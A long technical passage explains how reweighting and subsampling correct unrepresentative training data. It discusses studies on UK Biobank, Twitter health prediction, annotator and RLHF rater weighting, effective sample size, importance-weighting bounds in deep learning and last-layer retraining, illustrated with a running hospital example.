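Weighting can leave the sample mismatched with the population on any quantity left off the list. Before the 2016 US presidential election, many pollsters did not weight by education. Hartman and colleagues point out that even those who did often had too few white Midwestern voters with little education, because they had matched region, race and education separately. For estimates to be unbiased, the variation in the outcome that the listed quantities don't explain must be unrelated to the variation in who responds that they don't explain. Analysts can rarely verify this, and there are far too many possible combinations of characteristics to list them all.

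Kernel matching builds the list automatically. A kernel is a formula that scores how similar two people are, from nearly 0 for very different people to 1 for identical ones. For each patient in the sample, the method calculates how similar the whole population is to that patient on average, then looks for weights that give the weighted sample about the same average. If people like an 82-year-old patient on a low income are more common in the population than in the records, the weights of similar patients have to rise. The hospital's 10,000 patients would produce 10,000 averages to match, generally too many to match at once, so *kpop* closely matches the main patterns in the similarity scores and leaves the minor ones unmatched.

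Kernel matching, like a classifier, needs individual population records. It is worth the extra work when combinations of characteristics probably matter but nobody knows which ones. If the analyst knows which combination matters, adding it to the list of characteristics to match is simpler and easier to explain to a regulator.

### When cells are sparse or people are in the wrong one

All these methods can make predictions worse, even with a sensible target. In *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2021) used the words people wrote on Twitter to predict four measures of health in US counties: deaths from heart disease, suicides, life satisfaction, and the percentage of adults in poor or fair health. The data covered 6.06 million users in up to 2,041 counties, some with as few as 100 users. Twitter doesn't record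 age, gender, income or education, so they estimated these traits from each user's language.

They then sorted each county's users into demographic bins and weighted the bins to match the census. They used these weights to compute the county's average word frequencies, and a regression predicted the health measures from those averages. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and actual values in counties held out of training. Without weights, the correlation averaged 0.640 across the four measures. Weighting by age lowered it to 0.487 and weighting by income to 0.599, while gender made almost no difference (0.641) and education helped slightly (0.648). Using all four characteristics, raking gave 0.541, and post-stratification that assumed the characteristics were independent gave 0.627.

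Giorgi and colleagues blame two problems. First, estimated characteristics bunch together because the models that produce them pull extreme values towards the mean. The median estimated age was about 22 in the average county, whereas Pew Research Center surveys suggest about 29 for Twitter users nationally. Too few users therefore landed in the older bins, and those few received very large weights. Second, some bins are sparse. Age and income had ten or eleven bins each, compared with two each for gender and education, and a county with 100 users has too few to fill them reliably. An earlier study by Aron Culotta fits this explanation. It weighted users by gender and race in only the 100 most populous counties, and predictions improved for 20 of 27 health measures.

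They tried three remedies:

- Estimator redistribution stretches the estimated characteristics until their national distribution matches Pew's figures for Twitter users. Accuracy rose to 0.587 with age weights and 0.625 with income weights, still below the unweighted 0.640.
- Adaptive binning merges neighbouring bins until each holds a minimum number of users. Combined with redistribution and a minimum of 50, it brought income weighting to 0.674. Age weighting peaked at 0.636.
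- Informed smoothing adds k imaginary users to each county, with the same demographic mix as its population, before calculating the sample shares.

Smoothing changes the weights most in counties with few users. Suppose 20% of a county's people are 65 or over but only one of its 100 Twitter users is. That user's weight is 0.20/0.01 = 20. Smoothing with k = 10 adds ten imaginary users, two of them 65 or over, so the sample share becomes (1 + 2)/110, or 2.7%, and the weight falls to 7.3. In a county with 10,000 users and the same age shares, adding ten imaginary users would barely change the weight.

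The best combination used all three remedies and weighted by income, with a minimum bin size of 50 and k = 10. Average accuracy rose from 0.640 to 0.677, and accuracy for life satisfaction rose from 0.445 to 0.542. These gains are probably slightly too high, because the search for the best settings used the same four health measures as the final scores. Still, the difference from the uncorrected weights is large, and it came from changing only how the weights were calculated.

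Each training example in the study was a county, and the weights determined how much each person contributed to the county's features. Unlike the hospital's weights, they did not multiply a training loss. The results are therefore good evidence about bad weights, but not about how a model responds to a weighted loss. The hospital also has its patients' real ages, but if it had to guess their incomes from their postcodes, it would face the first problem too.

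### The UK Biobank weights

UK Biobank, a health database used in thousands of studies, is an example of careful weighting with good population data. It invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived near one of its 22 assessment centres, and 5.5% took part. In *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) compared 491,268 of these volunteers with 687,491 individual census records. They used only the records of people whose age and location would have made them eligible, because the target population was everyone invited rather than the whole country.

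The participation model used year of birth, sex, ethnicity, education, employment, region, housing tenure, number of cars, self-reported health and whether the person lived alone. LASSO selected from 4,820 predictors, made up of these variables and all their pairwise combinations. Weighting raised the share of volunteers reporting poor health from 4.4% to 8.5%, compared with 9.3% of the eligible population. It lowered the share who owned their homes from 89.9% to 75.3%, close to the census figure of 73.6%.

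Weighting also changed the relationships between variables. Among the unweighted volunteers, people born before 1950 were slightly less likely than younger people to report poor health, whereas in the population they are more likely to. Across pairs of yes-or-no variables, weighting removed 87% of the bias in these relationships on average. The model had used those same variables, so a better test was to leave both variables in a pair out of the model. The weights then removed about 69% of the bias. Weighting also raised the hazard ratio for death among people who did no physical activity, compared with the most active, from 1.34 to 2.03, though this result could not be checked against the census.

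Weighting reduced precision. Based on the spread of the weights, the weighted sample was about as precise as one of 200,800 equally weighted people, or 41% of the number of volunteers. A second calculation, based on particular regressions, gave an average of 32%.

In *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, Schoeler, Speed and colleagues (2023) built a separate set of weights by comparing volunteers with 21,816 people in the Health Survey for England on 14 variables. The weights, scaled to average 1, ranged from 0.02 to 50, about a 2,500-fold difference. Weighting reduced the effective sample size for the genetic analyses from 263,500–283,700 people to about 94,600–102,200. Of 1,690 genetic variants linked to some trait, a quarter had effects at least 20% smaller after weighting and 17% at least 20% larger, but none convincingly changed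 direction. Correlations between the genetic influences on different traits moved by up to 0.31, although only 5 of 153 changed significantly.

Both sets of weights rely on the recorded variables to capture why people volunteered, but those variables omit personality, for example. Neither study trained a predictive model. The studies show that weights can correct averages and associations in a badly skewed dataset. This makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that a simple model trained on the weighted data would suit the population better.

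### Weighting the people who supply the labels

In language processing, the unrepresentative people are often the annotators. Whether a tweet is offensive depends partly on the reader, and paid annotators may judge it differently from the public. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies post-stratification to the annotators. Its method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), copies annotations instead of giving them fractional weights.

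Suppose the population is half type A and half type B, but each tweet has six annotations from type A and three from type B. The weights are 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 for A and 0.5/0.333 = 1.5 for B. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so each B annotation gets one extra copy and the tweet ends up with six of each. Copying works with any training software, but it requires rounding the weights to whole numbers.

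Eckman and colleagues tested this on 3,000 real tweets with simulated annotators. Type B annotators were 5 to 30 percentage points more likely than average to find a tweet offensive, and type A annotators were 5 to 30 points less likely. As the gap between the types grew, models trained on unbalanced annotations became less well calibrated to the proportion of annotators who found each tweet offensive. After copying, calibration was about as good as with a representative pool. The F1 score, which combines the share of offensive tweets found with the share of flagged tweets that are offensive, hardly differed between models. Evaluating only yes-or-no predictions would therefore not have revealed the loss of calibration or its recovery after copying.

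For hate speech, which was much rarer in the labels, copying did not improve calibration across all tweets, but it looked more promising on tweets that annotators disagreed about. The simulation was also easier than a real task, because annotators differed only by type and the experimenters knew everyone's type. In practice, someone has to work out which characteristics affect the labels, and weighting on others won't help.

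The same idea now extends to chatbots, which developers train partly on people's preferences between alternative answers. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,394 raters that includes their demographics. They aimed to match the US totals for each of seven characteristics separately, including age and religion. To draw a panel of 145 raters, they used the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies, in which every possible panel roughly meets all seven targets. They trained one model only on the panel's preferences and another on all the raters' preferences, weighting each rater by their probability of selection.

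An AI judge then ranked the models' answers against principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on. For the largest model tested (8 billion parameters), the judge preferred the weighted version to the unweighted one 52.0% of the time. It preferred the panel version to the unweighted one 61.8% of the time, although the panel supplied a tenth as many comparisons.

Sana and colleagues conclude that choosing representative raters works better than correcting for unrepresentative ones afterwards, but their own proof makes this hard to accept. They show that the weighted objective equals the panel objective averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. The two approaches therefore represent the public equally well on average, and something else must explain the gap. They drew only one panel, which may have done better than most by chance. The panel model also trained for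 about 20 passes over its small dataset instead of two, though the ranking stayed the same when they shortened its training. The two-point advantage of weighting over no weighting isn't purely demographic either, because the weighted version also stopped prolific raters from counting more than others.

By contrast, *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports better overall estimates from equal weights than from weights based on group size. Its system uses a language model to simulate the opinions of different demographic groups, then combines them to estimate what a whole population thinks. The simulated opinions were least accurate for the groups with the largest weights, so weighting by group size amplified the worst errors. The study involved no training, but matching population shares can increase error whenever the information about a heavily weighted group is poor.

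### Subsampling

An analyst can also discard some records from over-represented groups instead of giving them smaller weights. To reach an older share of 25%, the hospital could keep all 800 older patients and a random 2,400 of the younger ones. Matching the invented census table on income as well would leave only 2,500 of the 10,000 records, because the 300 older higher-income patients have to make up 12% of the total. Every remaining record would count equally, but the hospital would lose three quarters of its data.

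When there are too many characteristics to divide the sample into cells, a classifier can identify which records to discard. *Feature-Weighted Maximum Representative Subsampling* (Hauptmann and Kramer, 2026) describes a procedure that trains a classifier to distinguish the sample from a representative dataset, removes the few records it most confidently identifies as unrepresentative, and repeats until the classifier does no better than guessing.

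They compared this with weighting on eight datasets, after removing 90% of the cases with a positive outcome from part of the training data. Making no correction gave the best average rank on AUC. Subsampling came a close second, while classifier weights and kernel weights did worse. The differences were small throughout. On an income prediction task, for example, the AUC was 0.838 with no correction, 0.837 with subsampling, 0.831 with classifier weights and 0.820 with kernel weights.

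This result is not evidence against weighting in general. Randomly removing positive cases makes the outcome look rarer than it is, but it doesn't change what positive cases look like. A model trained on such data will underestimate everyone's risk but may still rank people well enough to keep a high AUC. AUC therefore could not detect the main damage, but it would fully reflect any loss of precision from the weights. A shortage of older patients is a different fault, and the experiment provides little evidence about it.

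Hauptmann and Kramer modified the procedure to discard fewer people by correcting less for the characteristics that differ most between the two datasets. They applied it to a German study of resilience and voting, conducted in a university city, with a national survey as the reference. The original procedure dropped about 501 participants, while the most extreme setting of the new one dropped only 143. At that setting, however, the new procedure matched the datasets almost entirely on sex. It no longer corrected for characteristics such as education and employment, on which a university city differs most from the rest of the country.

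## How weights change a trained model, and what they cost in precision

Weighting keeps all 10,000 of the hospital's records, but it makes estimates less precise because a small part of the data carries much of the total weight. The benefit depends on the model, since the same weights can change a simple model a great deal and a flexible one hardly at all.

### Effective sample size

Suppose the hospital estimates a model's average loss in the target population by the weighted average Σwᵢℓᵢ / Σwᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the loss on record i. Multiplying a random quantity by w multiplies its variance by w². If the losses are independent and share the same variance σ², the estimate therefore has the variance

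σ² Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)²

An unweighted average of m records has the variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

With equal weights this is simply the number of records. With unequal weights it is always smaller.

| Target | Weight, older | Weight, younger | Σwᵢ² | Effective sample size | Part of the variance due to older patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
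| The sample's own shares | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Population shares | 3.125 | 0.815 | 13,927 | 7,180 | 56% |
| Equal shares | 6.25 | 0.543 | 33,967 | 2,940 | 92% |

Standard errors grow by 18% under the population target and by 84% under equal shares. The increase is larger under equal shares because almost all the uncertainty in the overall estimate then comes from 800 people, as the last column shows.

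Weighting adds no information about those 800 older patients. They all have the same weight, w, which cancels in the formula for that group alone: (800w)²/(800w²) = 800. Their mean loss and its standard error are the same whether w is 1 or 6.25. Some software treats weights as counts, so under the population target it would count 2,500 older patients instead of 800. Its confidence intervals for that group would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.8.

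The formula assumes that losses vary equally in every group. If older patients' losses had four times the variance of younger patients' losses, weighting to the population would reduce precision as much as cutting the sample from 10,000 to about 3,320. The reduction also depends on the quantity being estimated, which is why the two calculations for the UK Biobank volunteers gave different figures.

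### What large weights do to the error bound

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, worked out how far the weighted training loss can stray from the true loss in the target population. For a model fixed in advance and a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

true loss ≤ weighted loss + 2M log(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2 E[w²] log(1/δ) / n)

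Here M is the largest possible weight and E[w²] is the average squared weight. Because the weights average 1, n/E[w²] is the effective sample size, n_eff, so the last term is √(2 log(1/δ)/n_eff). For the hospital, at 95% confidence, the two added terms total 0.025 with equal weights, 0.030 under the population target and 0.046 under equal shares. Choosing the best of many candidate models widens the margin further.

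An upper bound may overstate the error, so Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Under mild conditions, the weighted loss of some model in the family differs from its true loss by at least √((E[w²] − 1)/(4n)) with a fixed positive probability. E[w²] − 1 is the variance of the weights, so very uneven weights do reduce precision.

The hospital's age weights can't exceed 6.25, but weights computed from continuous characteristics may have no upper limit. Suppose the records follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the target has the same centre but a standard deviation of 10. Very few records lie far from the centre, where much of the target lies. In a sample of n records, the largest weight is on the order of n^0.99, so the choice of model depends almost entirely on a few records.

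Cortes and colleagues simulated training a classifier with exactly correct weights. When the sample's spread was 0.3 times the target's, the error was still near 50% after 5,000 examples, but it fell quickly when the spread was 0.75 times the target's. The results differ because the average squared weight is finite only when this ratio is above about 0.71.

### Simple and flexible models

In the example of the follow-up calls, one call length had to serve everyone, so raising the older patients' share from 8% to 50% lengthened the call from 10.8 minutes to 15. Now let the model use one length for younger patients, c_y, and another for older patients, c_o. The weighted loss becomes

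(1 − q)(c_y − 10)² + q(c_o − 20)²

Each term can reach zero without affecting the other, so the best lengths are 10 and 20 minutes for every q strictly between 0 and 1, and the weights no longer matter. The weights also don't matter with real, noisy records, because the best c_o is the average time that the 800 older patients needed, and their common weight cancels out of that average.

Most models fall between these extremes. A logistic regression might have a separate intercept for older patients but use the same coefficient for blood pressure in both groups. If blood pressure predicts admission equally well at every age, weighting only adds noise to that coefficient. If it predicts admission better among the young, no single coefficient fits everyone. The model is then misspecified in Shimodaira's sense, and the weights determine which age group it fits more closely.

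Dockès and colleagues show the difference in a simulation. Age affected both the chance of disease and the two measurements used to predict it, and the target population was older than the training sample. A flexible classifier did well on the older population without weights because it had learned a boundary between sick and healthy people that was correct at all ages. A linear classifier did badly on the older population, and weighting improved its performance.

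Dockès and colleagues then predicted whether UK Biobank participants smoked, training on 90,000 people and testing on 9,000 with a different age distribution. Weighting again helped the linear model, but it made gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, less accurate. Gradient boosting still outperformed the linear model with or without the age shift. They attribute its loss of accuracy to the extra variance from weighting, which brought no benefit because the model already captured the pattern at both ends of the age range. They recommend always including an unweighted flexible model as a baseline, because it can be hard to beat.

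These results cover the case where the mix of ages changes but the relation between features and outcome is roughly the same in every age group. They don't show that a flexible model works well for every group. A model flexible enough to fit older patients separately can still have too few of them to learn from, and weights cannot make up for that shortage.

### Why weights can fade in neural networks

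A neural network with enough parameters can memorise its training data and classify every record correctly, so reducing the error on one record doesn't require increasing it on another. Whether weights still affect the result depends on the loss function and the training procedure. The standard argument uses a linear model, where one can follow each step.

Let y be 1 for patients who had an emergency admission and −1 for the others. The model computes a score θ·x from the features x and its parameters θ, and predicts an admission if the score is positive. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m = y(θ·x) is positive for a correct prediction and grows with the model's confidence. Suppose the data are linearly separable, meaning that some θ gives every record a positive margin.

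Doubling such a θ doubles every margin. Every loss falls, but no prediction changes. There is consequently no best finite θ, and the parameters keep growing for as long as training continues. Once the margins are large, the loss is very close to e^(−m), and a record with weight w contributes

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

A weight w therefore has the same effect as subtracting a fixed amount, log w, from the record's margin. For a weight of 3.125, this amount is about 1.14, which is large when margins are around 2 but negligible when they have grown to 100.

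Suppose the only feature is a risk score, and the two patients nearest the boundary are a younger one who scored 40 and was not admitted, and an older one who scored 50 and was. Without weights, the boundary settles at 45. With the population weights, it is at about 45 − 0.67/a, where a is the model's steepness, or how much θ·x rises per point of the risk score. At a steepness of 1, the boundary is at 44.3, further from the older patient. At a steepness of 10, it is at 44.9, so the weights barely move it even though they are still in the loss.

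With many records, those nearest the boundary come to dominate the loss, because e^(−m) shrinks fastest for the others. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of θ converges to the maximum-margin solution, the boundary farthest from the nearest records on either side. Its position depends on where the records lie, not on their number or weights. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses this result to explain why such models can do well on new data. Many boundaries fit the training records perfectly, but training leads towards one with a large margin, which gives better guarantees on new data.

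However, convergence is extremely slow. In the two-patient example, each tenfold reduction in the loss adds only about 0.46 to the steepness. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slowness partly explains why further training can help even after the model fits the training data perfectly.

### Byrd and Lipton's experiments and what followed

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether nonlinear networks behave the same way. They trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, using 5,000 of each and weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the networks predicted the more heavily weighted class much more often. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the fraction of test images that the networks labelled as dogs.

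The networks also largely agreed on individual images. Across 17 weightings, an average of 82% of the models gave a test image the same label. Networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The 82% is slightly inflated by comparison, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine networks for each weighting, which removes some of the randomness. Flipping 5% of the training labels, so that the true classes overlapped, made no difference as long as the network could still memorise the data.

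For a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the training data to stabilize, but people usually train that model for only three or four. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a weight's effect depends on training time than that weights do nothing in ordinary use. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later analyzed this fading formally, covering both the course of training and the accuracy of the resulting model.

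*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains the early benefit using a small network trained on images of four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, the common from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to each digit's number of examples, it had learned all these distinctions about equally well by step 70. These results come from the training images, so they don't show how well the network would do on new images.

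Their mathematical model replaces the network with two layers of freely adjustable numbers and uses the squared loss. In this model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the table of training labels. If the common classes have R times as many examples as the rare ones, distinctions between common classes are √R times as strong as those between rare classes and take 1/√R of the time to learn. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class size make the model learn both kinds of distinction at the same speed. Training reaches the same solution with or without the weights, because the model has enough parameters to fit every label exactly.

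### Keeping the effect of the weights

Early stopping, the simplest response to fading, ends training while the weights still matter, usually when results on held-out data stop improving. But the stopping time then partly determines how strongly the weights affect the model, so two analysts with identical sample weights and different stopping rules may in effect be training for different target populations.

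L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, has a similar side effect. It keeps margins from growing without limit, so subtracting log w still matters. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, it restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, didn't restore the effect, which fits this explanation because dropout doesn't penalise large parameters. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also restored some of the effect, though the reason is unclear.

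The follow-up calls show how a penalty and weights interact. If younger patients get c minutes and older patients get c + d, adding a penalty of 0.1 × d² to the weighted loss makes the weights affect the result, which they didn't do without a penalty. Older patients get 14.7 minutes when they make up 8% of the target population and 17.4 minutes when they make up 25%. With a penalty a tenth as large, the same change of target lengthens their call by only 0.7 minutes, from 18.9 to 19.6. Byrd and Lipton objected that the weights' effect depends on the size of the penalty, which has nothing to do with the target population.

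Another reply is to change the loss. The argument that the effect of weights fades assumes a loss that falls exponentially as the margin grows, and *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) examines how convergence to the maximum-margin solution depends on that tail. Multiplying an older patient's margin by a constant, instead of multiplying the loss, has a lasting effect. If the constant is one half, the two-patient boundary settles at 43.3, because the older patient must be twice as far from the boundary to reach the same loss. A cost-sensitive loss of this type works even when the model can separate the data. Zhao and Thrampoulidis's model shows that switching to the squared loss is not enough by itself.

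Subsampling also continues to have an effect after long training, because it changes which records are present and so can move the maximum-margin boundary. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cat or dog images, the balance of predictions shifted, and weighting the loss to compensate did not shift it back. They suggest subsampling as an alternative to weighting when the training set is large enough. The hospital may not meet that condition, since it has only 800 older patients.

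None of this is a concern for a logistic regression that predicts emergency admissions from twenty features. Some low-risk patients will have accidents and some high-risk patients will stay well, so in a dataset of 10,000 records the model won't perfectly separate patients who were admitted from those who weren't. The weights therefore keep their effect however long training runs.

### Retraining the last layer

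Much recent work avoids the problem by applying weights only when training the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a prediction. These methods first train the whole network in the ordinary way, then freeze every other layer and retrain the last one, with weights, on data held out from the first stage. Weights can affect the result again because the last layer is a linear model with comparatively few parameters and the network hasn't memorised the held-out records.

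In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why this works. In experiments that varied group shares, retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the original training data. The evidence went against their first explanation, that retraining brings the last layer close to a maximum-margin solution that treats small groups better. The retrained layer had not converged to that solution even after ten times the usual number of steps, and a group's smallest margin was a poor guide to its accuracy. The technique thus does little without a new target, but it is a stable way to apply one and takes little computation.

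The stability of last-layer retraining is still useful. Weighting the classes while training the whole network gave very poor worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs. Class-balanced retraining of that network's last layer raised worst-group accuracy to about the best that balanced training of a whole network achieved.

Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, go further and learn a separate weight for each held-out record. They keep a small target set in which everyone's group is known. After retraining the last layer, they estimate how a slightly larger weight on each record would change the loss of each group in the target set. For record i and target group g, the estimate is

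−(gradient of g's loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of record i's loss)

Each gradient points in the direction in which its loss rises most steeply, and H describes how sharply the weighted training loss curves around its minimum. The procedure raises the weight of records that would help badly served groups, lowers the weight of the others, retrains the last layer and repeats. Estimating the effect of each record on a whole network would take a great deal of computation, but a regularised last layer has few parameters and a single best solution.

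The table gives percentage accuracy in the worst-served group. Group DRO, which shifts weight to groups with high losses, was used to train the whole network.

| Method | Bird photographs | Celebrity photographs | Sentence pairs | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 70.0 |
| Last layer retrained on equal groups | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
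| Last layer retrained with learned weights | 92.9 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 71.7 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary training comes from balancing the groups. Learned weights add an average of one percentage point to retraining with equal groups, and on the celebrity photographs they do slightly worse than equal groups. Average accuracy over all records fell, so the gain for the worst-served group came partly from making the model less accurate for others.

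The learned weights generally rose for small groups, but the best models did not give groups equal total weight, and weights varied widely within each group. When Qiao and colleagues gave up to 40% of the held-out records wrong labels, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. On the bird photographs, almost all the mislabelled records from small groups ended up with weights near zero. A rule based on group size would have given those records more weight. The method needs correct labels in the target set. It also needs a further set for choosing the final model, because the weights can overfit the target set.

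The ordinary ratio of shares may also be too small for a retrained layer. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied two outcome classes with bell-shaped features and the squared loss. Let π be the rarer class's share, r = (1 − π)/π the ratio of the class shares, and δ the number of features divided by the number of retraining records. The weight on the rarer class that equalises the two error rates is

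r + (r − 1) δ / (2π − δ)

The weight on the rarer class that equalises the two classes' error rates depends on δ, the number of features divided by the number of records. With many records per feature, δ is near zero and the weight is about r, the ratio of common-class to rarer-class records. If the rarer class makes up 20% of the data, r is 4, but with only five records per feature, δ is 0.2 and the weight rises to 7. If δ exceeds 2π, where π is the rarer class's share of the data, no weight can equalise the error rates.

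Raising the weight above the ordinary ratio can add little. When the class centres lie four standard deviations apart, solving Stromberg and colleagues' equations gives an error in the worse-served class of 9.4% without weights, 5.6% with the ordinary ratio of 4 and 5.5% with a weight of 7. Subsampling the common class down to the size of the rare one gives 9.1%, because it leaves only two records per feature. The larger weight did have a clear advantage in tests on real photographs with just 20 retraining records.

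### Trimming, shrinking and optimised weights

If uneven weights reduce precision too much, an analyst can make them more equal, but the weighted data will then not match the target population. Trimming caps the largest weights. Shrinking moves all weights towards 1, for instance by averaging each weight with 1 or by taking its square root. Here is how each method changes the hospital's equal-share weights.

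| Treatment | Weight, older | Weight, younger | Older share after weighting | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 0.54 | 50% | 2,940 |
| Cap at 4 | 4.00 | 0.54 | 39% | 4,330 |
| Average with 1 | 3.63 | 0.77 | 29% | 6,250 |
| Square root | 2.50 | 0.74 | 23% | 7,710 |

These treatments introduce bias. The single call length, which should be 15 minutes under equal shares, drops to 13.9, 12.9 and 12.3 minutes. With only two groups, every treatment means choosing a lower share for older patients, so a cap replaces the target population even when it is presented as a technical adjustment. The methods differ more when there are thousands of distinct weights, because trimming then changes the weights of only a few records, while shrinking changes nearly all of them.

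Trimming makes most sense when the largest weights are probably estimation errors, as when a classifier is overconfident about a few people. Cortes and colleagues tried it in a simulation where the weights were exactly right. Capping the weights made no difference until it affected the largest 1%, and then it made the results worse. Results improved faster when they sorted the weights into bands and replaced each weight with its band's average. This makes the weights nearly equal if the bands are wide and barely changes them if the bands are narrow. They chose the width by cross-validation on the training data.

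Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, derive the best compromise for a simple case. Two groups have average outcomes that differ by D once the d features are taken into account, but the regression has no term for the group. Let p be the older patients' share of the sample, q their share of the target and s the share that the weights actually give them. In large samples, the expected squared error is the unavoidable noise σ² plus two terms:

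bias: [q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s²] D²

variance: σ² [s²/p + (1 − s)²/(1 − p)] (d + 1)/n

The bias is smallest at s = q, the usual weights, and the variance is smallest at s = p, no weights. The bracket in the variance term equals n/n_eff, so the variance is σ²(d + 1)/n_eff, and effective sample size directly measures what the weights cost. The total is smallest at

s* = (q + ηp)/(1 + η), where η = σ²(d + 1) / (n D² p(1 − p))

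Suppose the hospital predicts call lengths from 50 features, with D = 10 minutes and a noise variance of 100. With all 10,000 records and the population target of 25%, the best share is 23.9%, so the usual weights are nearly ideal. With 500 records, 40 of them from older patients, the best share is 15.1%. The best weights are weaker when samples are small, features are many or outcomes are noisy, and stronger when the groups differ greatly.

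The quantities in this formula are usually unknown, and most models are more complicated. Holstege and colleagues therefore hold out part of the data, train on the rest with some initial weights, and measure the loss on the held-out part using the full q/p weights. They then adjust the training weights, which can differ from q/p, in the direction that reduces this loss, and retrain.

They applied this to five existing methods on three datasets, retraining only the last layer. Performance improved in 12 of the 15 cases by a statistically significant amount at the 10% level, which is a lenient standard with five runs per case. Five of the improvements exceeded one percentage point, and the largest was 5.6 points. On the celebrity photographs, the benefit was greatest with about a tenth of the data. It was smaller with a twentieth, probably because the part set aside had become too small to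 guide the weights.

Holstege and colleagues recommend weaker weights when data are scarce, because their formula minimises average error in the target population and strong weights add variance, which increases that error. Stromberg and colleagues recommend stronger weights in the same situation, because they minimise the error of the worse-served class. Scarce data hurt the rare class most, so it needs a stronger weight to bring its error level with that of the other class. A hospital with few older patients therefore has to decide which aim it wants to pursue before it adjusts the weights.

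## When more weight or more data improves a group's results

Collecting records from more older patients takes time and money, but it can give the hospital information that it can't get by reweighting the data from its existing 800. Discussions of unrepresentative data often treat the two as versions of the same remedy. Most experiments on whether a group benefits from better representation changed which records were used for training, so their results only partly apply to weighting.

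### How a group's loss depends on the number of records

Rolf and colleagues describe the loss of group g with a formula that has three terms:

loss of group g ≈ σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of training records from the group and n is the total number. The first term shrinks only with more records from the group, while the second shrinks with more records from any group. The last term, δ_g, stays the same however much data is added. The constants σ_g and τ_g scale the first two terms, and p and q set how fast they shrink.

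To see where the terms come from, suppose diagnoses affect the length of a follow-up call in the same way at every age, but older patients need a fixed number of extra minutes. Every record helps estimate the effect of the diagnoses, but only older patients' records show how long their calls run after accounting for diagnoses. Rolf and colleagues show that for a linear model of this kind, the first term is the noise variance divided by n_g, so p = 1. Weighting the older patients more heavily does not change this term.

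The formula also gives the best allocation, meaning the group shares to aim for when collecting a fixed number of records. If γ_g is the group's share of the population and p is the same for all groups, the average loss in the population is lowest when each group's allocation is proportional to

(γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

At the optimal allocation, one more record from any group would lower the population's loss by the same amount. With p = 1 and equal σ, the exponent is one half, so the allocations are proportional to the square roots of the population shares. The square roots of 0.25 and 0.75 are 0.5 and 0.866, so older patients, whose population share is 0.25, should make up 0.5/1.366 = 36.6% of the records.

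The next table applies this to 10,000 records with a noise variance of 100. It shows only the first term of the formula, because the other two don't depend on the allocation.

| Older patients' share of the records | First term, older | First term, younger | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.125 | 0.011 | 0.039 |
| 25% | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| 36.6% | 0.027 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| 50% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

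The best dataset for a population with 25% older people contains 36.6% older people, because each extra record from a group improves the model less than the one before. When the records match the population, the model has seen fewer older patients, so an extra older patient's record lowers the average loss three times as much as an extra younger patient's. At the hospital's present share of 8%, it lowers the loss 44 times as much. Rolf and colleagues prove that with equal σ, the allocation that minimises the average loss never gives a group less than its population share if that share is at or below the average for all groups.

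The 36.6% figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If σ² for older patients were twice that for younger ones, the best share would be 45%, and if it were a third as large, the best share would be 25%. The best share also depends on the exponent. When Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to real data, the exponents for a group's own records ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54, well below 1. With p = 0.2, the best share is about 29%. Once older patients are no longer rare, increasing their share has little effect on the population average. In the table, moving from 25% to 36.6% lowers the average by only 0.001, although the older patients' own term falls by a third.

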